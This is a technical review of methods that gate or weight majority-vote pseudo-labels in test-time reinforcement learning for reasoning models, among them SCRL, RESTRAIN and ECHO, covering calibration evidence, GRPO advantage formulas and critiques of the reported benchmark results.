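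### Measured vote shares

On real questions, larger majorities are usually more accurate. *RESTRAIN* plots accuracy against majority size for Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, two base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. With 64 rollouts per question on DAPO-MATH, a large collection of mathematics questions, the majority answer was more accurate when the majority was larger, and accuracy dropped sharply for small majorities. But many more questions had a correct answer somewhere among the 64 rollouts than had a correct majority. Some of those correct minority answers may be luck, so the gap may overstate how much a better rule than voting could recover.

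Vakada and colleagues found the same pattern on 64 problems from MATH-500, where labels were more accurate with more rollouts and with larger vote margins. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan report that votes are less decisive on harder MATH-500 problems. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that vote share tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but warns that a vote share is not a probability of being correct.

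Vote share is calibrated if, among questions with a vote share of 70%, the leading answer is right 70% of the time. A gate doesn't strictly need calibration. If accuracy rises with vote share, a higher threshold gives cleaner labels even when the two numbers differ. But anyone who chooses a threshold of 0.7 without an answer key has to estimate the accuracy of the passing labels from their vote shares, which requires calibration.

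Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in more than 650 experiments, reported in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 responses per question from models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. When base models answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, they were well calibrated in nearly every case, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

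Their explanation starts from how base models learn. If a model gave its most likely answers 70% of the probability but was right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability, and training should make such an easy improvement. But the model can only make this correction if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. On a hard mathematics problem, it usually can't do that until it has done the reasoning. The argument also covers only training that imitates text, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning.

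Majority-vote training combines written reasoning with reinforcement learning, so neither condition holds. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned in writing about mathematics. On the easy word problems of GSM8K, the leading answer was almost always right even when its share was low. Models trained to follow instructions were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which is mainly competition-level problems. The same threshold can therefore reject correct labels on an easy set and accept too many wrong ones on a hard set.

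The clearest figures for confidently wrong answers come from medicine. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports how often all eight answers to a question agreed, and how often the unanimous answer was wrong:

| Question set | Unanimous (coverage), % | Unanimous but wrong (label noise), % |
|---|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 59 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59 | 17.7 |
| MedMCQA | 55 | 22.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 29 | 79.0 |

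Bad luck in sampling can explain little of this. An answer that is not the population mode has a probability of at most one half, so its chance of getting all eight votes is at most 1 in 256. In nearly all of these errors, the population mode itself must be wrong, and a gate that required unanimity would accept them all. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the model would then train mostly on errors.

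These are multiple-choice questions, so wrong rollouts have few options to spread across, and the figures are probably worse than for mathematics problems with open answers. They also vary by model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) describes a system that accepts a small model's answer when its samples agree and otherwise passes the question to a larger model. About 4% of the 219 answers accepted from the small model were wrong.

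*Unanimously Wrong* also supports the claim that outside information is needed to detect when the most common answer is wrong. When the model answered again with retrieved documents that argued against its answer, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The documents left most of the wrong answers unchanged, but an instruction to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of 746 answers.

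A second model may not catch the first model's confident mistakes, because it may make the same ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude models answered wrongly. Where they chose the same wrong option, GPT-4.1's confidence averaged about 0.85 and Claude's about 0.78. This evidence is weak, because there were only 12 such questions and the overlap between the models' errors was not statistically significant.

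### Token-level confidence

Token-level confidence could in principle help where votes cannot, because it does not depend on the final answers. The favourable evidence includes *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which compared right and wrong solutions to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, using 4,096 solutions per problem. The right solutions had higher average confidence.

A comparison like this may not show whether confidence distinguishes right from wrong solutions to the same problem or only easy problems from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten have a score of 1. For the second, one response is right and all ten have a score of 0. The score predicts correctness well across the 20 responses, but it can't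 distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question because they all have the same score.

They measured the two abilities separately, using five models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. For solutions to the same question, they used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right solution has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For questions, they used a similar measure, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher average confidence is the one the model answers correctly more often. Random guessing would give 0.5 on both measures.

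| Measure of confidence | Right against wrong, same question | Easier against harder questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logit gap (log ratio of the 1st and 20th most probable tokens) | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty (mean negative log probability of the top 20 tokens) | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Low entropy, a natural choice for a confidence gate, barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, scoring 0.50 on the two Qwen models. The logit gap scored 0.67 and 0.65 on those models but was barely above chance on GPT-OSS-20B. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all solutions, the logit gap scored higher, at 0.799, because about 99% of the pairs in the pool came from different questions. A large part of the separation in *Deep Think with Confidence* may also come from differences between its 30 problems.

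A confidence gate on whole questions can use the stronger signal in the right-hand column, while a gate that selects single rollouts depends on the weaker one. Even the stronger signal comes partly from the very easy and very hard questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong solutions, where a vote is most useful for training, the logit gap's score for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

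Confidence also depends on the kind of text a model is writing. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average confidence than ordinary words in all five models, so a solution with more notation can score higher. The end of a solution was more informative than the beginning. Zhou and colleagues used the last 500 tokens to weight the votes among 256 solutions, which raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7%, a small gain for 256 solutions per question.

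In *Unanimously Wrong*, the written reasons behind unanimous answers were similarly informative. Variation in meaning among the reasons separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro medicine.

The relation between confidence and correctness can even reverse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, for one 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning mode off but more likely to be wrong with it on. A confidence gate validated with reasoning off could therefore favour errors when reasoning is on.

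### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Most of these measurements come from models that are not being trained, but a gate has to work on a model that changes at every step. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key makes models' confidence less reliable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues tracked this change while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and true answers. On AIME 2024, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of overconfidence, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence is higher, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

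A fixed confidence threshold therefore becomes less strict as training goes on, as it does in image classification. A threshold of 0.95 would have started about one standard deviation above the model's mean confidence and ended about one standard deviation below it, even though the model had become more overconfident.

Ma and colleagues prove that the reward in such training never penalises excessive certainty, so nothing in it prevents all of the probability from collapsing onto one correct solution. They also claim to prove that training causes this collapse, but that does not follow, because any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward. Adding a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration in both studies, but computing that reward requires knowing which answers are right.

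These models trained on true answers, which majority-vote training doesn't use. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that the optimum of TTRL's objective, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, shifts probability towards the answer that was already most probable, so the true margin grows whether or not that answer is right. In one run by Wang and colleagues on AIME 2025, the average vote share approached 1 while almost all of the labels were wrong.

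## The case for rewarding only clear majorities

When rollouts barely agree, training without a strict gate still reinforces the leading answer strongly. Yan and colleagues made this argument for their method, SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning), which gates rewards on vote share and margin. SCRL also penalises answers that are probably wrong, so that the model can still learn something from questions without a clear majority. However, a gate on votes can't detect an error that nearly every rollout repeats.

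### Why weak majorities get the largest push

If a fraction $f$ of the rollouts match the pseudo-label, the mean reward is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. GRPO's formula then gives each rewarded rollout the advantage

$$A^+=\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

The other rollouts get $A^-=-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$, as *JURY-RL* (2026) also derives.

A smaller $f$ means a larger $A^+$. Each of the 28 leading rollouts on question A gets 0.38, compared with 1.29 for each of the 12 on B and 1.60 for each of the 9 on C. So a rollout that matches the nearly random label on C is reinforced four times as strongly as one that matches the label on A. This would be sensible with an answer key, since a rare success on a hard question is worth learning from. But with a majority vote, a small number of rewarded rollouts means the model's answers disagree and the label is less reliable.

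The advantage per rollout somewhat overstates the danger, because a weak majority also has fewer rollouts that receive it. The positive advantages add up to 10.6 on question A, 15.5 on B and 14.4 on C, so the doubtful label on C still has more total weight than the much safer one on A. In general the sum is $N\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is largest when exactly half of the rollouts agree. A leader with only 2 votes out of 32 gets 3.87 per rollout but only 7.7 in total.

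*Hi-TTRL* tracks this effect in a TTRL run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC questions. When the vote share was below 0.25, the labels were least accurate, and training reinforced wrong answers in a larger fraction of rollouts. When the share was 0.75 or more, training reinforced almost no wrong answers. Weak majorities were common at the start and became rarer, so a gate against them matters most early in training.

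Another possible remedy is to fix the size of the advantages. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replaced GRPO's advantages with +1 for rollouts that match the label and −1 for the rest. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. However, fixed values also change the balance between encouraging and discouraging answers. On question C they sum to 9 − 23 = −14, so the update mostly discourages answers, whereas GRPO's advantages always sum to zero. Some of the improvement may come from this extra discouragement.

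### How SCRL works

SCRL first checks whether a question qualifies for a positive label. The most common answer must have a vote share of at least 0.375 and a margin of more than 0.125 over the runner-up. With 32 rollouts, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least 5. Question A passes easily, question B just passes with 12 votes and a lead of 5, and question C fails both tests.

These thresholds are moderate, although SCRL's designers call the method strict. Yu and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each of 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. Answers with at most 5 votes were mostly wrong and answers with at least 45 were mostly right, but those in between were much harder to judge. SCRL's threshold of 24 votes out of 64 is well inside that middle range.

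Next, an answer gets a negative label if its vote share is below 0.125 and the average entropy of the rollouts that reach it is at least as high as the average for all rollouts on that question. The entropy condition is meant to avoid penalising a right answer that the model finds only occasionally but writes with confidence.

Finally, SCRL computes a reward for each rollout. Let $a$ be the rollout's answer, $p_a$ its vote share, $\hat a^+$ the positive label if there is one, and $\mathcal N$ the set of answers with negative labels. With $\bar H_a$ for the average entropy of the rollouts that give $a$, and $\bar H$ for the average over all rollouts, the reward is

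$$R=p_a\,\mathbf 1[a=\hat a^+]+(p_a-0.125)\,\mathbf 1[a\in\mathcal N]-0.1\,(\bar H_a-\bar H).$$

The first term rewards a clear majority in proportion to its share. The second is negative, because only answers with a share below 0.125 can be in $\mathcal N$. The third slightly favours answers that the model wrote with low entropy.

Scaling by vote share only changes how positive rewards compare with penalties on the same question. It can't make a whole question count for less, because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any common factor. On question A, rewards of 0.875 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Yan and colleagues nevertheless present the scaling as a way to match the strength of reinforcement to the strength of agreement.

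The table shows the result for the three example questions, leaving out the small third term. It assumes that every scattered rollout gives a different answer and that about half of these answers (7 on B and 8 on C) meet the entropy condition.

| Question and answers | Rollouts | Advantage in TTRL | Advantage in SCRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, leader | 28 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| A, runner-up | 4 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
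| B, leader | 12 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| B, runner-up and low-entropy scattered answers | 13 | −0.77 | −0.60 |
| B, high-entropy scattered answers | 7 | −0.77 | −1.07 |
| C, leader | 9 | 1.60 | 0.58 |
| C, runner-up and low-entropy scattered answers | 15 | −0.63 | 0.58 |
| C, high-entropy scattered answers | 8 | −0.63 | −1.73 |

SCRL changes almost nothing on A and little on B. On C it still makes the leading answer more likely, but also the runner-up and the scattered answers that the model wrote with low entropy. Training rules out some unlikely answers but does not settle which of the others the model will favor.

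A question that fails the gate therefore stays in training, unlike with the simple gate described in the first section. If three answers get 11, 11 and 10 votes, for example, no answer gets a positive label and none is rare enough for a negative one, so only the entropy term distinguishes the rollouts. Its values are tiny, but dividing them by their standard deviation scales them up to the usual size. The model then learns to prefer the answers it wrote with the lowest entropy.

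### Results on mathematics and science questions

Yan and colleagues tested SCRL on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training on the test questions as in TTRL. They either sampled 64 rollouts per question and trained on 32, or sampled 32 and trained on 16. The table shows accuracy in percent for two models with the smaller sample size. Minerva is a set of quantitative problems, many requiring knowledge of physics.

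| Test set | Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| AMC | 39.4 | 41.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Minerva | 31.6 | 29.5 | 14.5 | 41.6 |
| GPQA | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 | 25.4 |

AIME 2025 is a relevant test of the method because hard questions produce the weakest majorities. But it has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and differences of a few points are probably within the noise. The 7-billion-parameter model's improvement from 16.8% to 26.9% is equivalent to three questions, and the smaller model gained less than two. With 64 rollouts, which should make the votes more reliable, SCRL's score for the larger model was lower, at 22.8%, and its lead over TTRL shrank to 3.8 points.

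On Minerva, the larger model's accuracy under TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then fell, while SCRL trained stably and reached 41.6%. Minerva accounts for most of SCRL's average improvement of 7.7 points on that model. On the other four test sets, the average improvement was 2.8 points, or 1.9 with 64 rollouts. SCRL may be more useful for preventing collapse than for raising accuracy in runs that would have been stable without it.

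A test on unfamiliar questions also supports rewarding only clear majorities. After training on AIME 2025 alone, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.1% on MATH-500 with SCRL and 58.5% with TTRL. The difference was smaller on Minerva (2.9 points) and AMC (0.2 points). SCRL also preserved more variety. Before training, the model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 67.5% of the AMC questions. This figure fell to 54.2% after TTRL and 60.2% after SCRL.

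SCRL also slightly helped Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, which writes much longer solutions. On AIME 2025, SCRL scored 2.7 points higher than TTRL with a limit of 10,240 tokens per solution and 0.9 points higher with a limit of 15,360, both less than the value of one question.

On Minerva, the same gate lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score relative to TTRL, by 2.1 points at 32 rollouts and 4.0 points at 64. Yan and colleagues attribute this to answers that were too dispersed. The small model lacked the necessary physics knowledge, and correct answers could differ in rounding or be written in equivalent forms. The vote then split among answers that meant the same thing, and the gate often withheld the positive label. In such cases, recognising equivalent answers before counting votes might help more than changing the threshold.

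### How much the exact thresholds matter

Yan and colleagues varied the thresholds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 64 rollouts. These are the settings that change only the gate, with plain TTRL for comparison:

| Minimum vote share | Margin must exceed | AIME 2025, % | AMC, % |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate (TTRL) | No gate (TTRL) | 19.0 | 68.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 19.0 | 66.6 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 18.8 | 66.5 |
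| 0.375 | 0.0625 | 18.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 22.8 | 67.5 or 68.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 22.6 | 65.6 |

They read the AIME scores as evidence that hard questions need strict thresholds, but the differences could come from a single problem on which some runs settled on the right answer and others did not. The scores fall into two narrow groups, around 19 and around 22.7, and the gap between them is roughly the value of one question. The settings with other entropy weights or a lower cut-off for negative labels follow the same pattern, scoring either between 18.5 and 19.2 or between 22.1 and 22.8.

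AMC scores are less sensitive to single questions, but they don't support stricter thresholds either. The best score came with a margin threshold of 0.0625, and the worst came with the strictest margin. Yan and colleagues also report two scores, 67.5% and 68.5%, for what appears to be the same setting. That difference is larger than SCRL's 0.4-point lead over TTRL on AMC. They did not try a vote-share threshold above 0.375, so the sweep provides no evidence about stricter ones.

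### What the ablation shows about the gate

SCRL combines several changes, so its overall results can't show how much the gate contributes. Yan and colleagues removed one part at a time from Qwen2.5-3B's training with 32 rollouts:

| Method | AIME 2025, % | AMC, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| Full SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| SCRL without the gate | 3.9 | 41.8 |
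| SCRL without negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| SCRL without the entropy condition for negative labels | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| SCRL with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1 | 39.8 |

Removing the gate lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 4.5 points, a little over one question, and raised it on AMC by 0.3 points. These results are weak evidence that the gate helps on hard questions and no evidence that it helps on easier ones.

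The AMC result fits poorly with the argument that cleaner labels are what matters. Yan and colleagues tracked label accuracy for this model on AMC and found that SCRL's positive labels were more accurate than TTRL's, especially in the early steps. The gate worked as intended, but the version without it finished slightly ahead. Perhaps discarding correct labels hurt training as much as excluding wrong ones helped.

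Negative labels seem to matter more. Without them, SCRL scored lower than plain TTRL on both AIME 2025 and AMC, and lower than the untrained model on AIME 2025. The AIME differences amount to less than half a question, but its AMC score was 3.8 points below full SCRL and 1.7 below TTRL. The negative labels were almost always correct during training, partly because nearly any rare answer to a mathematics question is wrong.

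The entropy condition is harder to assess. At the start of training, right solutions had lower average entropy than wrong ones on all four mathematics sets that Yan and colleagues examined, for example 0.208 against 0.288 on AIME 2024. These averages combine solutions to different questions, whereas SCRL compares answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues made that same-question comparison for two Qwen models and found that entropy was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The condition may still help by reducing the number of penalised answers.

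The ablation shows that the rest of SCRL works badly without negative labels, but it does not show how well a simple gate would work when added to plain TTRL. A simple gate would drop the rejected questions altogether. If Yan and colleagues kept the entropy term in that run, every rejected question with more than one answer was still training the model, at full strength, to prefer low-entropy answers.

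### Tests of simpler gates

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, ran that comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH training set, once with plain TTRL and once each with vote-share thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, below which they discarded the question. They then measured accuracy on other questions:

| Minimum vote share | MATH-500, % | AMC, % | AIME 2024, % | GPQA, % | Average, % |
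|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate (TTRL) | 65.1 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 63.3 | 33.1 | 3.8 | 31.1 | 32.8 |
| 0.2 | 66.2 | 34.8 | 8.1 | 31.7 | 35.2 |

The threshold of 0.2 improved all four scores, by 2.1 points on average. This is better evidence for a simple gate than anything in the SCRL ablation, although it comes from one small model. The gate was also lenient, since all three example questions would pass it.

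Both thresholds made the labels more accurate at first, but the advantage faded until they were no better than TTRL's, at about 70%. As training made the rollouts agree more, fewer questions fell below the threshold, and the remaining errors were ones where the rollouts agreed on a wrong answer. Neither threshold improved reward accuracy, which fell from about 95% to 80% in the TTRL run. The better final scores may mean that keeping out bad labels early has a lasting benefit.

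Pan and colleagues did better with a filter based on the reasoning. The model judged its own solutions, and the program kept a question only if most of these judgements approved the majority answer. Together with training the model to judge and correct solutions, this filter raised the average to 36.9%. Adding the 0.2 threshold left the average almost unchanged, at 36.5%.

Yu and colleagues filtered rollouts instead of questions. They kept rollouts that matched the majority answer, up to half of the training sample, and filled the rest with rollouts that gave the rarest answers, which usually excluded the second most common answer. Used alone, this filter changed average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 45.9% to 46.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 40.3% to 40.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 35.3% to 38.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every question still receives a label, so rollouts that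 match a weak majority still earn a positive reward.

Another simple rule requires an answer to win more than half of the votes. No other answer can then tie with the leader, and no rewarded rollout can have an advantage of 1 or more. Of the three example questions, only A would pass. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to classification and other language tasks. They asked the model each question in 4 to 15 wordings. If the model gave the same answer to more than half of them, they trained it on that answer. Otherwise, they skipped the question.

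Across 11 datasets, training on these labels raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 8.36%. Adding a term that encouraged consistent probabilities brought the gain to 8.94%. Hejabi and colleagues used ordinary supervised training, which has no group-relative advantages to amplify a weak majority. They compared the method with the original model and an earlier consistency method, so the results don't show how much the majority requirement contributed.

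How strict such a rule is depends on the number of possible answers. With only two, the leading answer always has at least half of the votes, so the rule excludes only ties. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, trained a model with GRPO on its own consensus labels for internet memes. Its F1 score rose by 1.5 points on a four-class test of Arabic memes but fell by 1.0 point on a two-class test for hateful memes. They suspect that the unlabelled memes for the second task differed too much from the test set, so the number of classes may not be the reason.

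Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, apply a threshold of one half to the training run as a whole. After the usual rollouts, they train a temporary copy of the model to make its most probable tokens less likely, then sample more varied rollouts from it. These extra rollouts help choose the label from the start, but the main model trains on them only once the average vote share over recent steps exceeds one half. The full method averaged 50.9% across eight tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 50.2% for TTRL. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold either.

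### Thresholds on token-level confidence

A confidence threshold can act earlier than a vote gate by stopping a rollout before it reaches an answer. The idea comes from question-answering methods that involve no further training. *Deep Think with Confidence* removed low-confidence solutions before a vote. Keeping only the most confident 10% often gave the best accuracy, but keeping 25% or 50% worked better for some models and datasets.

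Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, brought this kind of filter into majority-vote training. Their rollouts form a tree. Several solutions share the same beginning and then branch, with more branches where the model is uncertain. While the model writes, the program tracks a moving average of token-level confidence and stops a branch in any of three cases:

- The average has fallen below a threshold.
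- Confidence near the end of the branch has declined for several steps in a row and is low.
- Entropy has jumped upwards for several steps in a row.

A warm-up phase sets the main threshold from the model's typical confidence values, so the same number doesn't have to be used for every model. The remaining branches then vote and receive rewards as in TTRL. ECHO therefore controls which rollouts vote but still gives rewards when the majority is weak.

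The confidence measure itself is questionable. Zhao and colleagues define it as the average probability of the $k$ most likely tokens. If $k=2$, probabilities of 99% and 1% average 0.5, and so does an even split. The measure depends only on the total probability of the top $k$ tokens, not on how that probability is divided among them.

After training with ECHO on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B reportedly found a right answer within 16 attempts on 58.3% of questions, averaged over five tests, compared with 51.3% for TTRL. This measure favors varied answers and doesn't show how often a single answer is right. The ablation lowers the MATH-500 score from 90.0% to 77.4%, but it removes the whole tree search, so the contribution of the confidence threshold alone is unknown. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The full method trained on AIME 2024 scores 33.3% on AIME 2025 in the main results and 54.3%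 in the ablation.

ECHO sets tighter limits on model updates from rollouts that ended with high confidence. Zhao and colleagues added these limits because early pseudo-labels are unreliable, and a model that learns too much from its most confident answers may stop exploring alternatives.

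## The case for weighting votes instead of cutting them off

Every gate treats questions just above and below its threshold very differently, even though the evidence is almost the same. With 32 rollouts, SCRL rewards a leading answer that has 12 votes to the runner-up's 7, but it would give no positive reward if one of those 12 rollouts had ended in a different answer. When the leading answer passes the gate, it gets all the credit, so rollouts with a correct minority answer count as wrong. The alternative is to let each answer's influence grow gradually with its support, as SoftMatch does for images.

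*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for weighting votes instead of cutting them off. Its method, DARE, bases rewards on the whole distribution of answers, because reducing the rollouts to a single label biases the reward and makes it fragile.

### RESTRAIN: every answer as a possible label

*RESTRAIN* has the most developed version of graded weighting. For each distinct answer $a_j$ to a question, the program works out the GRPO loss as if $a_j$ were correct. It then combines these losses, giving more weight to answers with a larger vote share $f_j$:

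$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}(x,a_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}.$$

The function $g$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma=0.5$. It has to rise as $f$ goes from 0 to 1, so its peak must be at 1, and the standard form would be $g(f)=e^{-(f-1)^2/2\sigma^2}$. On question A (28 votes to 4), this gives the leader a weight of 0.82 and the runner-up 0.18.

The table applies this formula to the three example questions, assuming again that every scattered rollout gives a different answer. The last column adds up the advantages a rollout gets under all the candidate labels.

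| Question and answers | Rollouts | Advantage in TTRL | Advantage with weighted labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, leader | 28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| A, runner-up | 4 | −2.65 | −1.68 |
| B, leader | 12 | 1.29 | 0.03 |
| B, runner-up | 7 | −0.77 | −0.06 |
| B, scattered answers | 13 | −0.77 | 0.00 |
| C, leader | 9 | 1.60 | −0.01 |
| C, runner-up | 8 | −0.63 | −0.02 |
| C, scattered answers | 15 | −0.63 | 0.02 |

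On B and C, each answer with a single vote has little weight, but together these answers hold about three quarters of the total, and their updates cancel nearly all of the leader's. The smooth rule therefore treats scattered votes much as a gate would. A steeper curve, without the 2 in the exponent, would give the leader on C about 0.13, still far below 1.60. A correct minority answer gains little directly. On question A, its main benefit is that training pushes it down about a third less.

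RESTRAIN's other two parts act on whole questions. If fewer than 3 of the 16 rollouts agree on any answer, the program sets all rewards to 0 and gives every rollout an advantage of −1. This gate is hard but very lenient. Giving every rollout the same penalty changes nothing on average, because the penalty pushes each rollout down in proportion to how often the model produces it, and the probabilities must still sum to 1. Any effect must come from the particular 16 rollouts drawn at each step, or from details of GRPO such as its limit on the size of updates.

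The last part is a weight for each question, which the program computes once by applying $g$ to the vote share under the starting model. This weight multiplies the loss after GRPO has normalised the rewards, so unlike SCRL's scaling by vote share, it changes how much a question counts.

### What RESTRAIN's results support

RESTRAIN trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 questions from DAPO-MATH and tested it on six separate sets of questions, four of them in mathematics. The other two are GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test in science and related subjects.

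| Training | Average on the mathematics tests, % | Average on all six, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34.3 | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| TTRL on high-agreement questions only | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 51.0 |
| True labels | 49.0 | 51.4 |

RESTRAIN scored 8.8 points higher than TTRL on average, while a hard gate that kept only the questions with high agreement added just 0.6 points. RESTRAIN also avoided the collapse in MATH-500 accuracy that occurred with TTRL after about 50 steps.

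The near-tie with true labels depends on the two science tests. RESTRAIN scored 80.9% on MMLU-STEM, compared with 73.7% for training on true labels, but it was 2.9 points behind on mathematics, the subject of the training questions. Its designers suspect that true labels make a model overfit to mathematics. The gap may also arise because MMLU-STEM scores depend heavily on answer format. The other model in the study, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, scored 8.6% on MMLU-STEM before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 62.0% after training on true mathematics labels. Much of that gain must come from learning to state an answer that the grading program can read. With OctoThinker, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8% on all six tests, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for true labels.

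The ablation on Qwen3-4B-Base complicates the case for smooth weights:

| Version of RESTRAIN | Average on all six tests, % |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 51.0 |
| Majority answer as the only label | 37.5 |
| No penalty for tiny majorities | 42.1 |
| Questions with tiny majorities dropped instead of penalised | 41.7 |
| No question weights | 47.7 |

With the majority answer as the only label, training collapsed and the model ended slightly below its starting point. Giving every answer the same weight was just as bad, at 37.6%, so the graded label weights seem essential to this method. But without the penalty, the two sets of smooth weights together averaged 42.1%, no better than TTRL's 42.2%. The method beat TTRL only when it combined the smooth weights with the hard penalty. The question weights barely changed the mathematics average, which was 46.3% without them and 46.1% with them. They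 helped mostly on MMLU-STEM, where the score fell by 17 points when they were removed.

The result also depended heavily on the settings. Halving $\sigma$ to 0.25 lowered the average to 42.2%, and doubling it to 1 lowered it to 37.0%. A penalty of 0.1 gave 44.0%, and a penalty of 2 gave 39.1%. Moving the cut-off for the penalty from 3 agreeing rollouts to 2 gave 42.5%, and moving it to 5 gave 43.0%. Each change lowered the average by at least 7 points, which removed most or all of the advantage over TTRL. Someone without an answer key could not find the one combination that worked, and it may not be the right one for another model.

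One reported result also looks like a copying mistake, because the run with a cut-off of 8 has exactly the same six scores as the run that used only the majority answer as a label. The finding about label weights doesn't depend on that result, because a separate run with $\sigma=0$, which also puts all the weight on the majority answer, averaged 37.5% with different individual scores.

The comparison of frozen and updated question weights is easier to interpret. When the program recomputed the weights from the current model, training collapsed around step 100. With weights frozen at the start, accuracy kept improving. Without question weights, the model learned slightly faster at first but deteriorated sharply after 1,500 steps. Updating the weights creates a feedback loop because training on a majority answer enlarges the majority, which raises the question's weight and strengthens the next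 update. A gate that uses current vote shares also lets more questions through as the model becomes more confident.

### PC-Dr.DPO: more cautious updates after close votes

Wang and colleagues, who separated sampling error from a wrong population mode, designed PC-Dr.DPO to deal only with sampling error. It uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In each pair, the preferred response gives the pseudo-label and the rejected one gives another answer. Each question contributes eight pairs, drawn from 32 rollouts. (ScPO, an earlier method of this kind, weights pairs by the vote margin.)

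For each pair $i$, let $\nu_i$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how far the model has already moved towards the preferred response since the start of the current training step. A value of 0.5 means that it has not moved. PC-Dr.DPO sets a temperature $\beta_x$ from the vote share and uses it to weight the pairs:

$$\beta_x=2\,p_{(1)},\qquad w_i=\frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}}{\sum_k\nu_k^{1/\beta_x}}.$$

The update from each pair is proportional to $w_i(1-\nu_i)$. A low vote share gives a low temperature, which shifts weight to pairs with a high $\nu_i$. The model has less left to learn from those pairs, so the update tends to be smaller.

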